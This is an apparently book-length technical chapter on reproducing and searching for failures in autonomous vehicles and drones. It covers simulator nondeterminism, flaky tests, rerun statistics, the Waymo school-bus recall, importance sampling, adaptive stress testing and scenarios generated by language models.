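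The team first preserves the evidence by copying the car's log before new data overwrite it and recording the exact versions of the software, map, settings and sensor calibration. It then reconstructs the scene as a test scenario, specifying the positions and movements of the worker, the cones and the other traffic, and replays it to the same software. If the car drives off again, the team checks that it did so for the same reason, and varies the light, the distances and the length of the wait to learn which of them matter. The engineers change the software only after these tests, then run the new version through the original scenario and its variants. These scenarios become a *regression test*, which every later version must pass so that the fault doesn't return unnoticed.

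Each step can go wrong. Ten cameras that each take 30 eight-megapixel pictures a second, at one byte per pixel, produce about 8.6 terabytes an hour, so cars compress or discard most of what they record. Compression removes fine detail that people don't miss but that a neural network may have responded to, so the software may read the sign correctly in the compressed picture after misreading it in the original. The team can store uncompressed data from the seconds around an unusual event, but only if the car detects the event, and in this case it drove on without detecting anything unusual.

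Logs often omit the software's internal state as well. A tracking program stores which objects have moved, and after six seconds it may have reclassified the motionless worker as part of the roadworks. If the team starts the replay when the car pulls away, the program has no stored history and classifies the worker as a person. Starting 30 seconds earlier lets the program rebuild that history, if the log goes back that far.

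The reconstructed scene can repeat the original mistake, because the positions in the log come from the same sensors and software that may have failed. If the car mistakenly placed the worker on the pavement, the reconstruction will too, and the team will wrongly blame the decision software for driving on. A bystander's video gives an independent check. By the following week, the contractor may also have moved the cones, the map supplier may have deleted the roadworks, and a simulator update may have changed how the simulated tyres grip.

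A successful replay may not reveal why the car failed, since it could drive past the sign for several reasons. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao et al., 2026) notes that one collision may result from recognizing another road user too late, and another from unstable steering. The method records which parts of each picture influenced the driving software, whether those parts were relevant to driving, how uncertain the software was, and how steadily it steered and braked. A second AI model uses these records to diagnose the weakness and propose test variations that target it. If a car detects a stationary bus but doesn't brake, for example, the variations focus on how it interprets obstacles. The diagnosis can be plausible but wrong, so the team should test it by changing only the supposed cause. If the car drove off because its tracker lost a worker who was standing still, it should keep waiting when the worker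 shifts his feet every few seconds.

### Why identical runs differ

A simulator is *deterministic* if the same starting state and the same actions always produce the same result. Many driving simulators aren't, because they run on game engines, which prioritize smooth graphics over exact repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews the likely causes.

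A game engine calculates movement in small time steps. If the length of each step depends on how long the computer took to draw the last picture, a busy computer takes fewer, longer steps, and the cars follow slightly different paths. Fixing the step length removes this problem. The engine also divides its work among several threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side, and the operating system may let them finish in a different order each time. The order affects the arithmetic because computers round their results. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a difference can grow once a car's next action depends on it. Simulators also use random numbers, for example to set pedestrians' routes. These numbers repeat only if the team fixes the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates the rest.

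Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. They programmed cars and pedestrians to follow set paths at a T-junction and ran each of six tests 1,000 times, with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. They used other programs to load the processors by up to 95%, to imitate a busy simulation computer. They allowed positions to vary by one centimetre, since a tolerance of a metre would not distinguish a collision from a near miss.

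| Test | Largest deviation | Largest deviation before any collision, at no more than 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically none |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically none | Practically none |

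The deviations in the table are standard deviations across repeated runs, taken at the moment when they were largest for any car or pedestrian. A single run could deviate by more. Even a standard deviation of 3 centimetres can make a test unreliable. If the delivery car must stop at least 2 metres from the worker and its stopping distances are normally distributed around 2.02 metres, it would fail about a quarter of runs, although the car has not changed.

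Teams that run thousands of scenarios overnight tend to load their computers heavily, so a failure that appears in a batch may vanish when an engineer reruns it alone the next morning. Chance and colleagues advise ending each test at the first collision because this simulator's results vary too much afterward. That rules out some important cases, such as the Cruise taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian after the first impacts.

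The experiment used one computer and a version of CARLA that is now old, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Any team can still use the method by running one scenario many times on its own equipment before trusting a result. In an earlier study, the researchers tried the engine's settings for making behaviour more repeatable and found no significant improvement.

A team can make a run repeatable by running everything on a single processor core, as the debugging program rr does, but this can also remove the fault the team is looking for. Suppose the delivery car chooses its next action every 100 milliseconds, and the program that reads the worker's sign takes between 80 and 110. When that program is late, the car acts on an old image. A faster laboratory computer, or a simulator that waits for every program to finish, will not reproduce the delay. The team has to log when each message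 arrived during the drive and replay the messages with the same timing.

Testers can find out whether the simulator or the car's software is varying by feeding the software the same recorded inputs many times. If its commands differ between runs, the variation will also occur on the street, and testers should treat it as a property of the car.

### Flaky tests

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky tests were common across two open-source simulators and five test set-ups. They also trained programs to recognize a flaky test from a single run. In three of the set-ups, the programs scored 82% to 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flaky tests they caught with the share of their warnings that were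 right. Recognizing flaky tests this way saves reruns, but it doesn't show why a test is flaky.

Many teams discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined, and excluded them from its data. One reason to discard them is that companies often test each software change automatically and block it if a test fails. *SensoDat* (2024) points out that a flaky test can block a change even when only the test code is at fault. If 500 tests each fail by chance in 1% of runs, the probability of at least one false failure is about 99%.

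The team could run every test three times and report a failure only if at least two runs fail. That cuts the chance of at least one false alarm among the 500 tests to about 14%. But a real fault that appears in 20% of runs would then be reported only 10% of the time, compared with 49% if one failure in three were enough. This rule suits a check on every small change, while a team investigating a known failure should examine every failed run.

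Another approach is to run the same test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an earlier method called digital siblings, which prioritizes results that both simulators agree on. Agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one simulator caused the failure. But when they disagree, the failure may still be real and depend on something that only one of them models, such as glare on a wet road.

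### How many reruns a repair needs

If the delivery car drives off in 20% of reruns, a single clean rerun means little, because four in five are clean. As with the drone's missions, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that every rerun is clean falls to 5.5% after 13 reruns and 4.4% after 14. The team therefore needs 14 reruns to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

| Share of reruns in which the failure recurs | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that ten reruns all miss it |
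|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |
| 0.3% | 998 | 97% |

The last row is realistic. In early tests by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three strayed by more than about 10 centimetres. With only 100 runs, the researchers would have had a 74% chance of seeing no such deviations, which is why they chose 1,000.

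Testing a repair takes as many clean runs as the team needed to find the fault. If the failure occurred in 20% of runs and the repair had no effect, the software would still pass 14 runs in a row 4.4% of the time, so 14 clean runs are good evidence that the repair reduced the failure rate. But they are poor evidence that it reduced the rate enough, because a repair that only lowered it to 5% would pass all 14 about half the time.

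This calculation treats the 20% as known, but teams usually estimate it from a few runs. Suppose the old software fails in 3 of 14 runs and the new software fails in none of 14. If the two versions were equally bad, all three failures would occur in the old version's runs 11% of the time. With 25 runs of each version, and five failures against none, the figure drops to 2.5%. The team should rerun the old version on the same computers in the same week, because a simulator update alone could have stopped the failure. Fourteen runs of one scenario without a failure cover only that scenario. Testing thirty variants, with different distances and light, would take 420 runs if the old failure rate was 20% in each.

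### Log replay

The simplest kind of *log replay* feeds recorded camera pictures and radar returns to the software and stores the resulting commands without carrying them out. This is a good way to check whether a new version correctly reads the raised sign in pictures that the old version misread.

To learn whether the car would have stopped safely, testers need closed-loop simulation, in which the commands move the simulated car. They often make the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works as long as the car behaves as it did in the log, but it can become unreliable when testers evaluate a repair that changes the car's behavior.

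Log replay can fail a good repair because the recorded vehicles don't react to the car's new behaviour. In another incident, say, the car drove past the sign at a steady 10 m/s with a van 15 metres behind it. In the replay, the repaired software brakes at 5 m/s² and stops the car after two seconds and 10 metres. The van continues at 10 m/s, as recorded, and hits the stationary car half a second later. A real driver who reacted within one second and braked equally hard would have stopped at least 5 metres short.

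A bad version of the software can also pass a log replay. If an oncoming lorry braked in the log because the car had pulled out, it will brake at the same moment in every replay. A new version that pulls out a second later will have a gap that no real driver would have left.

The replay quickly becomes unreliable. Half a second after the repaired car starts to brake, it is more than half a metre behind its recorded position, and the stored pictures no longer show what its cameras would see. Testers can set a limit on this distance and ignore everything after the car exceeds it. They will then learn that the car began to brake, but not how the encounter would have ended.

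### Road users that react

Testers can replace recorded road users with *reactive actor models*, programs that respond to what the car does. Simple ones follow a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, published in 2000, calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Others, such as TrafficGen, learn from recorded traffic. Do and colleagues observe that such learned models are designed to produce realistic traffic in general, not to target the weaknesses of a particular driving system.

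With a reactive driver, the van now brakes for the car, but it stops in time only if the driver reacts within 1.5 seconds. If every modelled driver reacts in one second, the simulation will show no collisions, even if one real driver in ten takes longer than 1.5 seconds and the repair would therefore cause a collision in 10% of such encounters. The assumed reaction time matters because rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

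Reactive actors can also erase the original failure. If the car hit a cyclist who was looking at a phone, a model trained on ordinary cyclists will usually brake or swerve, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the scene was harmless. It is safer to keep everyone on their recorded paths until the car departs from its recorded behavior, and then let the models take over. The testers can repeat the run with quick, average and slow reactions and report the range of outcomes. The models add their own random variation, so the testers need more reruns.

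### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta, where the rule is similar, while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

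Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, the feature predated the release and had not caused this before, so the fault arose from a change to a different part of the software. Miles driven before an update may therefore not show how safely the cars will drive after it.

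In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. In October its engineers examined a rise in such events, found the behaviour described above and wrote a fix. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November.

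The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes the dispute between Waymo and the Austin school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November the district told Waymo that five violations had occurred since the company's 5 November letter about the update. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, because installation took until 17 November. That delay can't explain the violations in January, when the district's total reached 24.

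The district cited 19 violations when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school runs, according to an email from NHTSA. If those 19 include the five after 5 November, there were 14 violations between the start of the school year and that date, and 10 in the next ten weeks, which included the winter holidays. Waymo claimed a "material improvement" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin, reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The counts can't confirm or rule out an improvement because they don't include how many stopped buses the cars met.

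#### More than one cause

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a violation on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

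Replaying only the car's sensor data might never reproduce this failure, because the wrong answer came from a human assistant. Investigators would also need the assistant's reply, its timing and the images on the assistant's screen. The repair described in the recall stops a car from prioritizing a clear path for other vehicles over waiting for the bus. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests this car was trying to clear a path, so that repair may have been irrelevant.

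Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall explains even the earlier cases. In many of the videos, he notes, the car never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas Waymo describes cars that were stopped or stopping. He suggests, as speculation, that a broader change to machine learning might be responsible. The videos are good evidence that Waymo's description is incomplete, but they don't establish a second cause because they can't show what the software perceived.

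#### Attempts to recreate the conditions

Waymo and the district tried to recreate the conditions. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. The Verge (2026) reported that Waymo also collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions, and that its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing the company was evaluating each incident.

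The interest in light patterns suggests that engineers suspected that the cars were misreading the buses' signals, which would be a different fault from the one in the recall. Waymo says it validated the November repair, but the recall report doesn't describe how, or whether the old software failed the same tests. These accounts also don't establish that anyone got a car to repeat a violation in the parking lot.

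Four hours may have been too short in any case. If each car had met a bus every three minutes, there would have been 160 encounters, and a fault that occurs in one encounter in 200 would have had a 45% chance of never occurring. A parking lot may also lack the moving traffic that caused a car's software to classify the car as an obstruction.

#### The 2026 inquiry

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

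Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that the word "most" is hard to interpret because NHTSA treats the total as confidential. If there were, for example, 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the repair and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate fell by about three quarters. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That record resembles a run of clean tests of unknown length, and it depends on how many of the buses carry cameras.

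A company that can't yet reproduce a failure can exclude the situation from its operating conditions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Koopman wanted Waymo to do this with school buses, but that the company declined to suspend service in school districts. Waymo was more cautious in 2026 about a different fault, which could lead some of its cars to drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing the repair.

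### Obstacles in defence

Military testers follow the same steps with less evidence. *Jamming*, which drowns radio signals in noise, can cut a drone's data link, and the only full log may then be on board a drone that crashed in enemy territory. Even a recovered log may contain only the position that the navigation receiver calculated, not the signals it received, which testers need to recreate the interference. Recording those signals at 20 million samples a second and four bytes a sample fills 288 gigabytes an hour. Broadcasting the recording outdoors could disrupt civil aircraft, so testers may have to play it to the drone through a cable or in a shielded room. The drone then can't fly, and the interference doesn't change as it would if the drone turned or climbed.

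Deception makes it harder to establish what happened. Austin's investigators had video from the bus, but after a drone attacks what may have been a decoy, its own side may be unable to inspect the target. Log replay has another weakness here, since an opponent who sees the drone change course may move the decoy or switch on a jammer. Anyone building a reactive model of that opponent has to guess at tactics the opponent hides. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, and people who play the enemy can react plausibly, but they won't react identically in 14 reruns.

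A vehicle's *signature*, the way it appears to radar, infrared cameras or sonar, is often classified, so a developer whose engineers lack clearance may have to work with a generic substitute. If the failure depended on the real signature, the substitute won't trigger it, and runs without a failure won't show that the problem is gone. Evaluators with clearance may reproduce the failure but be unable to tell the developer which detail caused it. If the supplier keeps its software closed, evaluators can see that a failure recurs but can't check why. The Department of Defense lists data security, data realism and such "black box" components among the main difficulties of testing autonomy.

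Safety rules on test ranges can end a flight before the failure develops. A drone that failed after chasing a target for two minutes at 50 m/s had flown 6 kilometres, which may be farther than the range's safety zone allows. Safety officers will not let it repeat a low pass over people or carry a live warhead to reproduce a failure. Testers can run the software on a cheaper stand-in aircraft, but one that flies at half the speed gives the software twice as long to react over the same distance, so a fault caused by late decisions may disappear.

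## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Testers can reproduce only failures that have already happened. In simulation, they can look for dangerous cases before anyone gets hurt, and run far more encounters than a fleet could drive. They use these runs to find failures for engineers to repair, and also to estimate how often the system would fail in use, so that an authority can decide whether to allow the system.

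Searching for failures is different from estimating how often they happen, but people often confuse the two because both produce a list of simulated crashes. Suppose a search program runs a delivery car through 1,000 simulated roadworks scenes and the car hits a road worker in 200. The program picked those scenes because they were hard, so one in five is not an estimate of the car's failure rate on real streets. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the rate is low either, because the program may have missed the scenes in which the car fails.

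### Why random sampling takes so long

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo simulation, in which testers draw scenes at random, in their real-life proportions, and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, testers expect np failures in n runs, and the count typically varies by about √(np) in either direction. The relative standard error, which is this variation as a share of the expected count, is 1 ÷ √(np). Testers therefore need about 100 failures to reduce it to 10%.

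If one run in a million fails, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, those runs would take 32 years on one computer or 12 days on 1,000. The next software update may require a new estimate. To claim only that the failure rate is below one in a million, the rule of three requires about 3 million runs without a failure.

Aviation has even rarer failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft, gives the example of a dangerous encounter with a probability of one in a billion. Estimating that probability to within 10% would take 100 billion random runs.

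### Importance sampling

Testers can avoid most of these runs by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting the result, a method called *importance sampling*. Let x be everything random in a run, P(x) its probability in real life, and q(x) its probability in the testers' simulation. Let F(x) be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The real failure probability is the sum of P(x)F(x) over every possible x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the value unchanged and gives the sum of q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × F(x).

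This second sum is an average over runs drawn from the testers' simulation. Each failure counts as its weight, P(x) ÷ q(x), and each success counts as zero. Testers therefore add up the failures' weights and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose the delivery car hits the worker only if a lorry hides him and he turns his sign at that moment. The two events are independent and each happens in one run in 1,000, so both happen in one run in a million. The testers raise the probability of each to one in ten. The car now fails in 1% of runs, and each failure has a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.1)², or 0.0001. The estimated failure rate averages 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, which matches the original rate.

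The relative standard error is now √(0.99 ÷ 0.01n), or √(99 ÷ n), so 9,900 runs bring it down to 10%. One computer can finish them in 28 hours instead of 32 years.

In real problems, failures have different weights. If a simulated driver chooses an action ten times a second for ten seconds, the weight is the product of 100 ratios. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 14,000, and if every ratio is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives this as a reason why many methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

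Testers also need to know the real-life probabilities. For aircraft, researchers derived them from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States, accounting for links between variables (higher aircraft tend to fly faster, for example). For cars, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* warns that testers can underestimate the crash rate if simulated drivers at a roundabout don't keep the same distances as real drivers. Importance sampling doesn't correct such errors. If lorries actually hide the worker in one run in 200, the true failure rate is five in a million, and more runs will narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate without bringing it closer to that rate.

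### How sampling can hide a failure

The correction works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the car could fail. Suppose the car has a second fault, which makes it hit a cyclist when two other rare conditions coincide. This also happens once in a million runs, so the true failure rate is two in a million. If the testers built their simulation around the lorry and left out the cyclist, they will estimate one in a million with an error of 10%, and that error margin will not account for the failures they missed.

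*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one remedy, which is to draw some of the scenes from ordinary traffic. This sampling will eventually reach every kind of failure, but may take a very long time. If a tenth of the runs come from ordinary traffic that includes cyclists, the second fault appears once in ten million runs, with a weight of 10. In 9,900 runs, the testers have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it. Nearly every team would still report one in a million. A team that did see it would add 10 ÷ 9,900 to its estimate and report about one in a thousand, which is far too high.

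Testers can also use early results to guide the sampling. In the *cross-entropy method*, they run a batch of scenes, keep those that came closest to failure, make similar scenes more likely in the next batch, and repeat. This helps when nobody knows which conditions matter, but it can concentrate all the runs on the first fault found. Starting several searches from different hazards, including those found by STPA, reduces this risk. Testers can also check whether weighted and random runs give the same rate of near misses, which are common enough to measure both ways.

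### Boundary search

Testers who want to find failures but don't yet need a failure rate can look for a *performance boundary*, where a small change in the scene causes a large change in the outcome. The fog test did this for one factor, visibility, by narrowing down the level at which the delivery car stops reading the sign.

Naval test facilities use the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, to search many factors at once for conditions that make uncrewed underwater vehicles fail. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates RAPT on a simulated vehicle that had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal, then return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The search varied six coordinates, two for each of three square obstacles, which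 were 400 metres wide and could be anywhere in the area.

RAPT first simulates some layouts and records whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it got back. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for untested layouts and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It next simulates layouts where the predicted result changes steeply and the uncertainty is high, updates the model and repeats. Finally, it groups the results by outcome and lists neighbouring layouts whose outcomes differ.

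Pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes help test ranges that can conduct only a few live runs. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) shows a pair in which moving one obstacle slightly changes the outcome. The vehicle collides in one run. In the other, it avoids the collision, calculates that it has too little fuel left to go around, and heads for the recovery point. An engineer can compare the two runs to see which decision changed.

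Boundary search works less well when the same layout can produce different results. Mullins and colleagues ran each of 40,000 layouts ten times, simulating drifting navigation and varying currents. In different runs, one layout produced a full success, a safe return without completing the mission, and a completed mission that broke a safety rule. They then tried the search on artificial problems with increasingly wide bands of uncertain results. In the widest bands, the search spread its tests about as evenly as a plan that ignores the results.

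The search can also miss a small pocket of failures far from any boundary it has found. With six factors, a pocket that spans a tenth of each factor's range fills a millionth of the space, and 10,000 random tests would have a 1% chance of hitting it. A boundary also doesn't show how often the vehicle will encounter the conditions near it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures occur only after a series of unlucky events at particular moments. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely series of events that leads to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS system that large airliners already carry. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically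 and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

In this method, a program plays the adversary by controlling the chance events in a simulation, here mainly how the pilots fly when they have no advice to follow. It picks an event at each step and tries to maximize a score:

- A near collision adds a fixed bonus.
- If the aircraft miss each other, the score falls by the distance between them at their closest point, which steers the search towards narrower misses.
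- Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen event.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely near collision scores highest. For example, a near collision that requires a 1-in-10 event and a 1-in-100 event scores higher than one that requires a single 1-in-10,000 event. The program learns by trial and error, returning to opening sequences of events that scored well while still trying those it has explored less.

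The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software that hid its internal state, so the researchers couldn't set up each moment directly. Instead, their program chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), this avoids the need to control everything explicitly in a complicated simulator with sensor, aircraft and pilot models. Engineers can also use the list of seeds to replay a failure if the simulator is deterministic.

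Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 attempts at each, and found near collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. In one of these, an aircraft told to climb began climbing from below the other. In some others, a pilot first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised and then complied, which real pilots don't normally do. For the remaining 82 encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Mathematical proof can rule out a failure under stated assumptions, but it is hard to apply to large systems without simplifying them.

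The 18% comes from a search for failures, so it is not a failure rate. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran about six million encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic with a later version of ACAS X, the probability of a near collision was 0.017%, about a thousandth of the search's figure. The probability for TCAS was 0.022%.

Lee and colleagues also extended the method to compare a new system with an old one. The program runs both from the same seeds and scores highest when only the new system fails. A developer could use this to look for faults introduced by a software update, like the one that changed how Waymo's cars treated stopped school buses.

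### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Researchers can also estimate crash rates by training an adversary for importance sampling. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated traffic that normally behaves like recorded human traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes a nearby car more likely to do something dangerous, such as cut in. Importance weights then correct for the added danger in the crash-rate estimate.

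The network learns when to intervene from moments that could lead to a crash, but these are scarce. The researchers estimated at each moment whether a crash could follow within a short time, such as one second. They deleted the moments when it couldn't, joined the rest and trained the network only on those, a method they call *dense reinforcement learning*. In a first trial, where the network's only task was to cause as many crashes as possible, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes. Intervening only at critical moments also keeps the weights from becoming extreme, because the ratio is exactly 1 whenever the traffic behaves normally.

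The table shows how many tests the researchers needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
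| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track and responded to simulated vehicles. The millions of comparison tests were calculated rather than driven. The table leaves out the computing needed to train the network, but the researchers reused the network from the first row on a second driving program without retraining, and the reduction was again about a thousandfold.

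In the first row, the car crashed once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in about 310 runs in trained traffic, which is about 20,000 times as often. About 9,400 tests would have been enough if all the crashes had carried the same weight, but their weights were unequal, so 91,000 were needed.

Feng and colleagues also found that a poor training method can bias the estimated crash rate. In one experiment, the network learned from traffic that it was controlling. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the crash rate estimated with the finished network was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed sampling scheme.

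The tests vary the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. The method greatly reduces the testing needed to measure crashes in a model of ordinary traffic, but a city planning to admit driverless cars still needs evidence that its own traffic behaves like the model.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the *curse of rarity*. Dangerous events are so rare, and can occur in so many different scenes, that most data contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng argue that the problem comes from the combination of rare events and a very large number of variables, and that the shape of the distribution, which engineers often describe as a "long tail" of unusual events, isn't essential.

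The rarity of dangerous events hampers training as well as testing. A neural network learns from batches of examples, and each batch produces an average correction to the network's internal values. If one example in a million shows a dangerous event, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 examples contain none, so the corrections are mostly random with respect to that event. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the corrections is at least a million times larger than if the network ignored the ordinary examples. They mainly assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to learning about the danger.

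Dangerous encounters become harder to study as cars get safer, because a car that has half as many also collects half as many examples per mile. In object recognition, common cases can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually work only for ratios below a thousand to one. Several small errors in a row can also cause a crash even if each would be harmless alone, and such sequences are even rarer.

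The rarity of failures also makes it harder to train tools that choose tests. Yang and colleagues train a network to predict which scenes will make a vehicle fail. They start with results from a similar vehicle, then correct the predictions as they test the vehicle itself. They balance each training batch between failures and successes, which requires finding some failures first.

Liu and Feng suggest three kinds of remedy: training on more rare events, giving the software better general reasoning, and keeping the car out of danger, for example with roadside sensors that detect hazards around corners. If a developer trains a car on failures found by a search, evaluators need to run a separate search, for the same reason they keep test data hidden.

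### Scenarios written by language models

The methods above search through factors testers have already chosen. Language models can suggest new kinds of scene, such as a child running out between parked cars, and write the code to simulate them. Showing that this code runs is much easier than showing that it reveals new faults.

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, had a language model turn descriptions of hazards into programs for the CARLA driving simulator. Of the 200 scenarios they checked, 94.2% had no syntax errors, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% included all the required elements. These figures measure how well the model writes scenarios, not how many faults the scenarios reveal in a car.

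The two researchers also report 100% coverage from over 1,000 scenarios, but their index reaches 100% once each setting of each factor has appeared at least once. They divided five factors, such as speed and distance, into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 settings, so nine well-chosen scenarios would score 100%. There are 15,120 possible combinations, and 1,000 scenarios can include at most 7% of them. Their separate figure for high-risk combinations, 87%, is more informative, though it depends on which combinations they classed as high-risk.

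Hodge and colleagues tested whether a language model finds more failures than chance. Their system under test was a simulated robot in a round room that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model wrote a layout, a second criticised it, and the first revised it. The next layout depended on a simple rule. If the robot failed often enough in simulation, the model wrote a similar layout, and otherwise it wrote a new kind. The whole process ran on a laptop, which suits organisations that must keep their safety data private.

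The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with 512 random ones from each of two generators, running every layout 50 times. The robot failed more often in the language model's layouts than in either random set. But its typical score was also higher there, so the model produced many easy layouts and some very hard ones.

One fault can cause many failed runs. Two of the three worst layouts had almost the same description, a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and one was a revision of the other. In 50 runs of the revised layout, the robot had 89 collisions, which may all have had one cause. Hodge and colleagues measured success, collisions and the variety of layouts, and grouped failures by reading the descriptions. They also noticed that small language models tend to repeat a few themes. A better way to count faults is to repair one and rerun all the failed layouts.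 The layouts where the robot now succeeds probably shared that fault.

In this experiment, a scenario was realistic if it obeyed the rules of the room. When the researchers removed the room's description from the model's instructions, the model produced obstacles larger than the permitted size. Without the robot's description, it placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. The second model and an automatic format check reduced such errors. Similar rules could keep a simulated car out of a wall, but obeying them wouldn't show that the car's driver behaves like a person.

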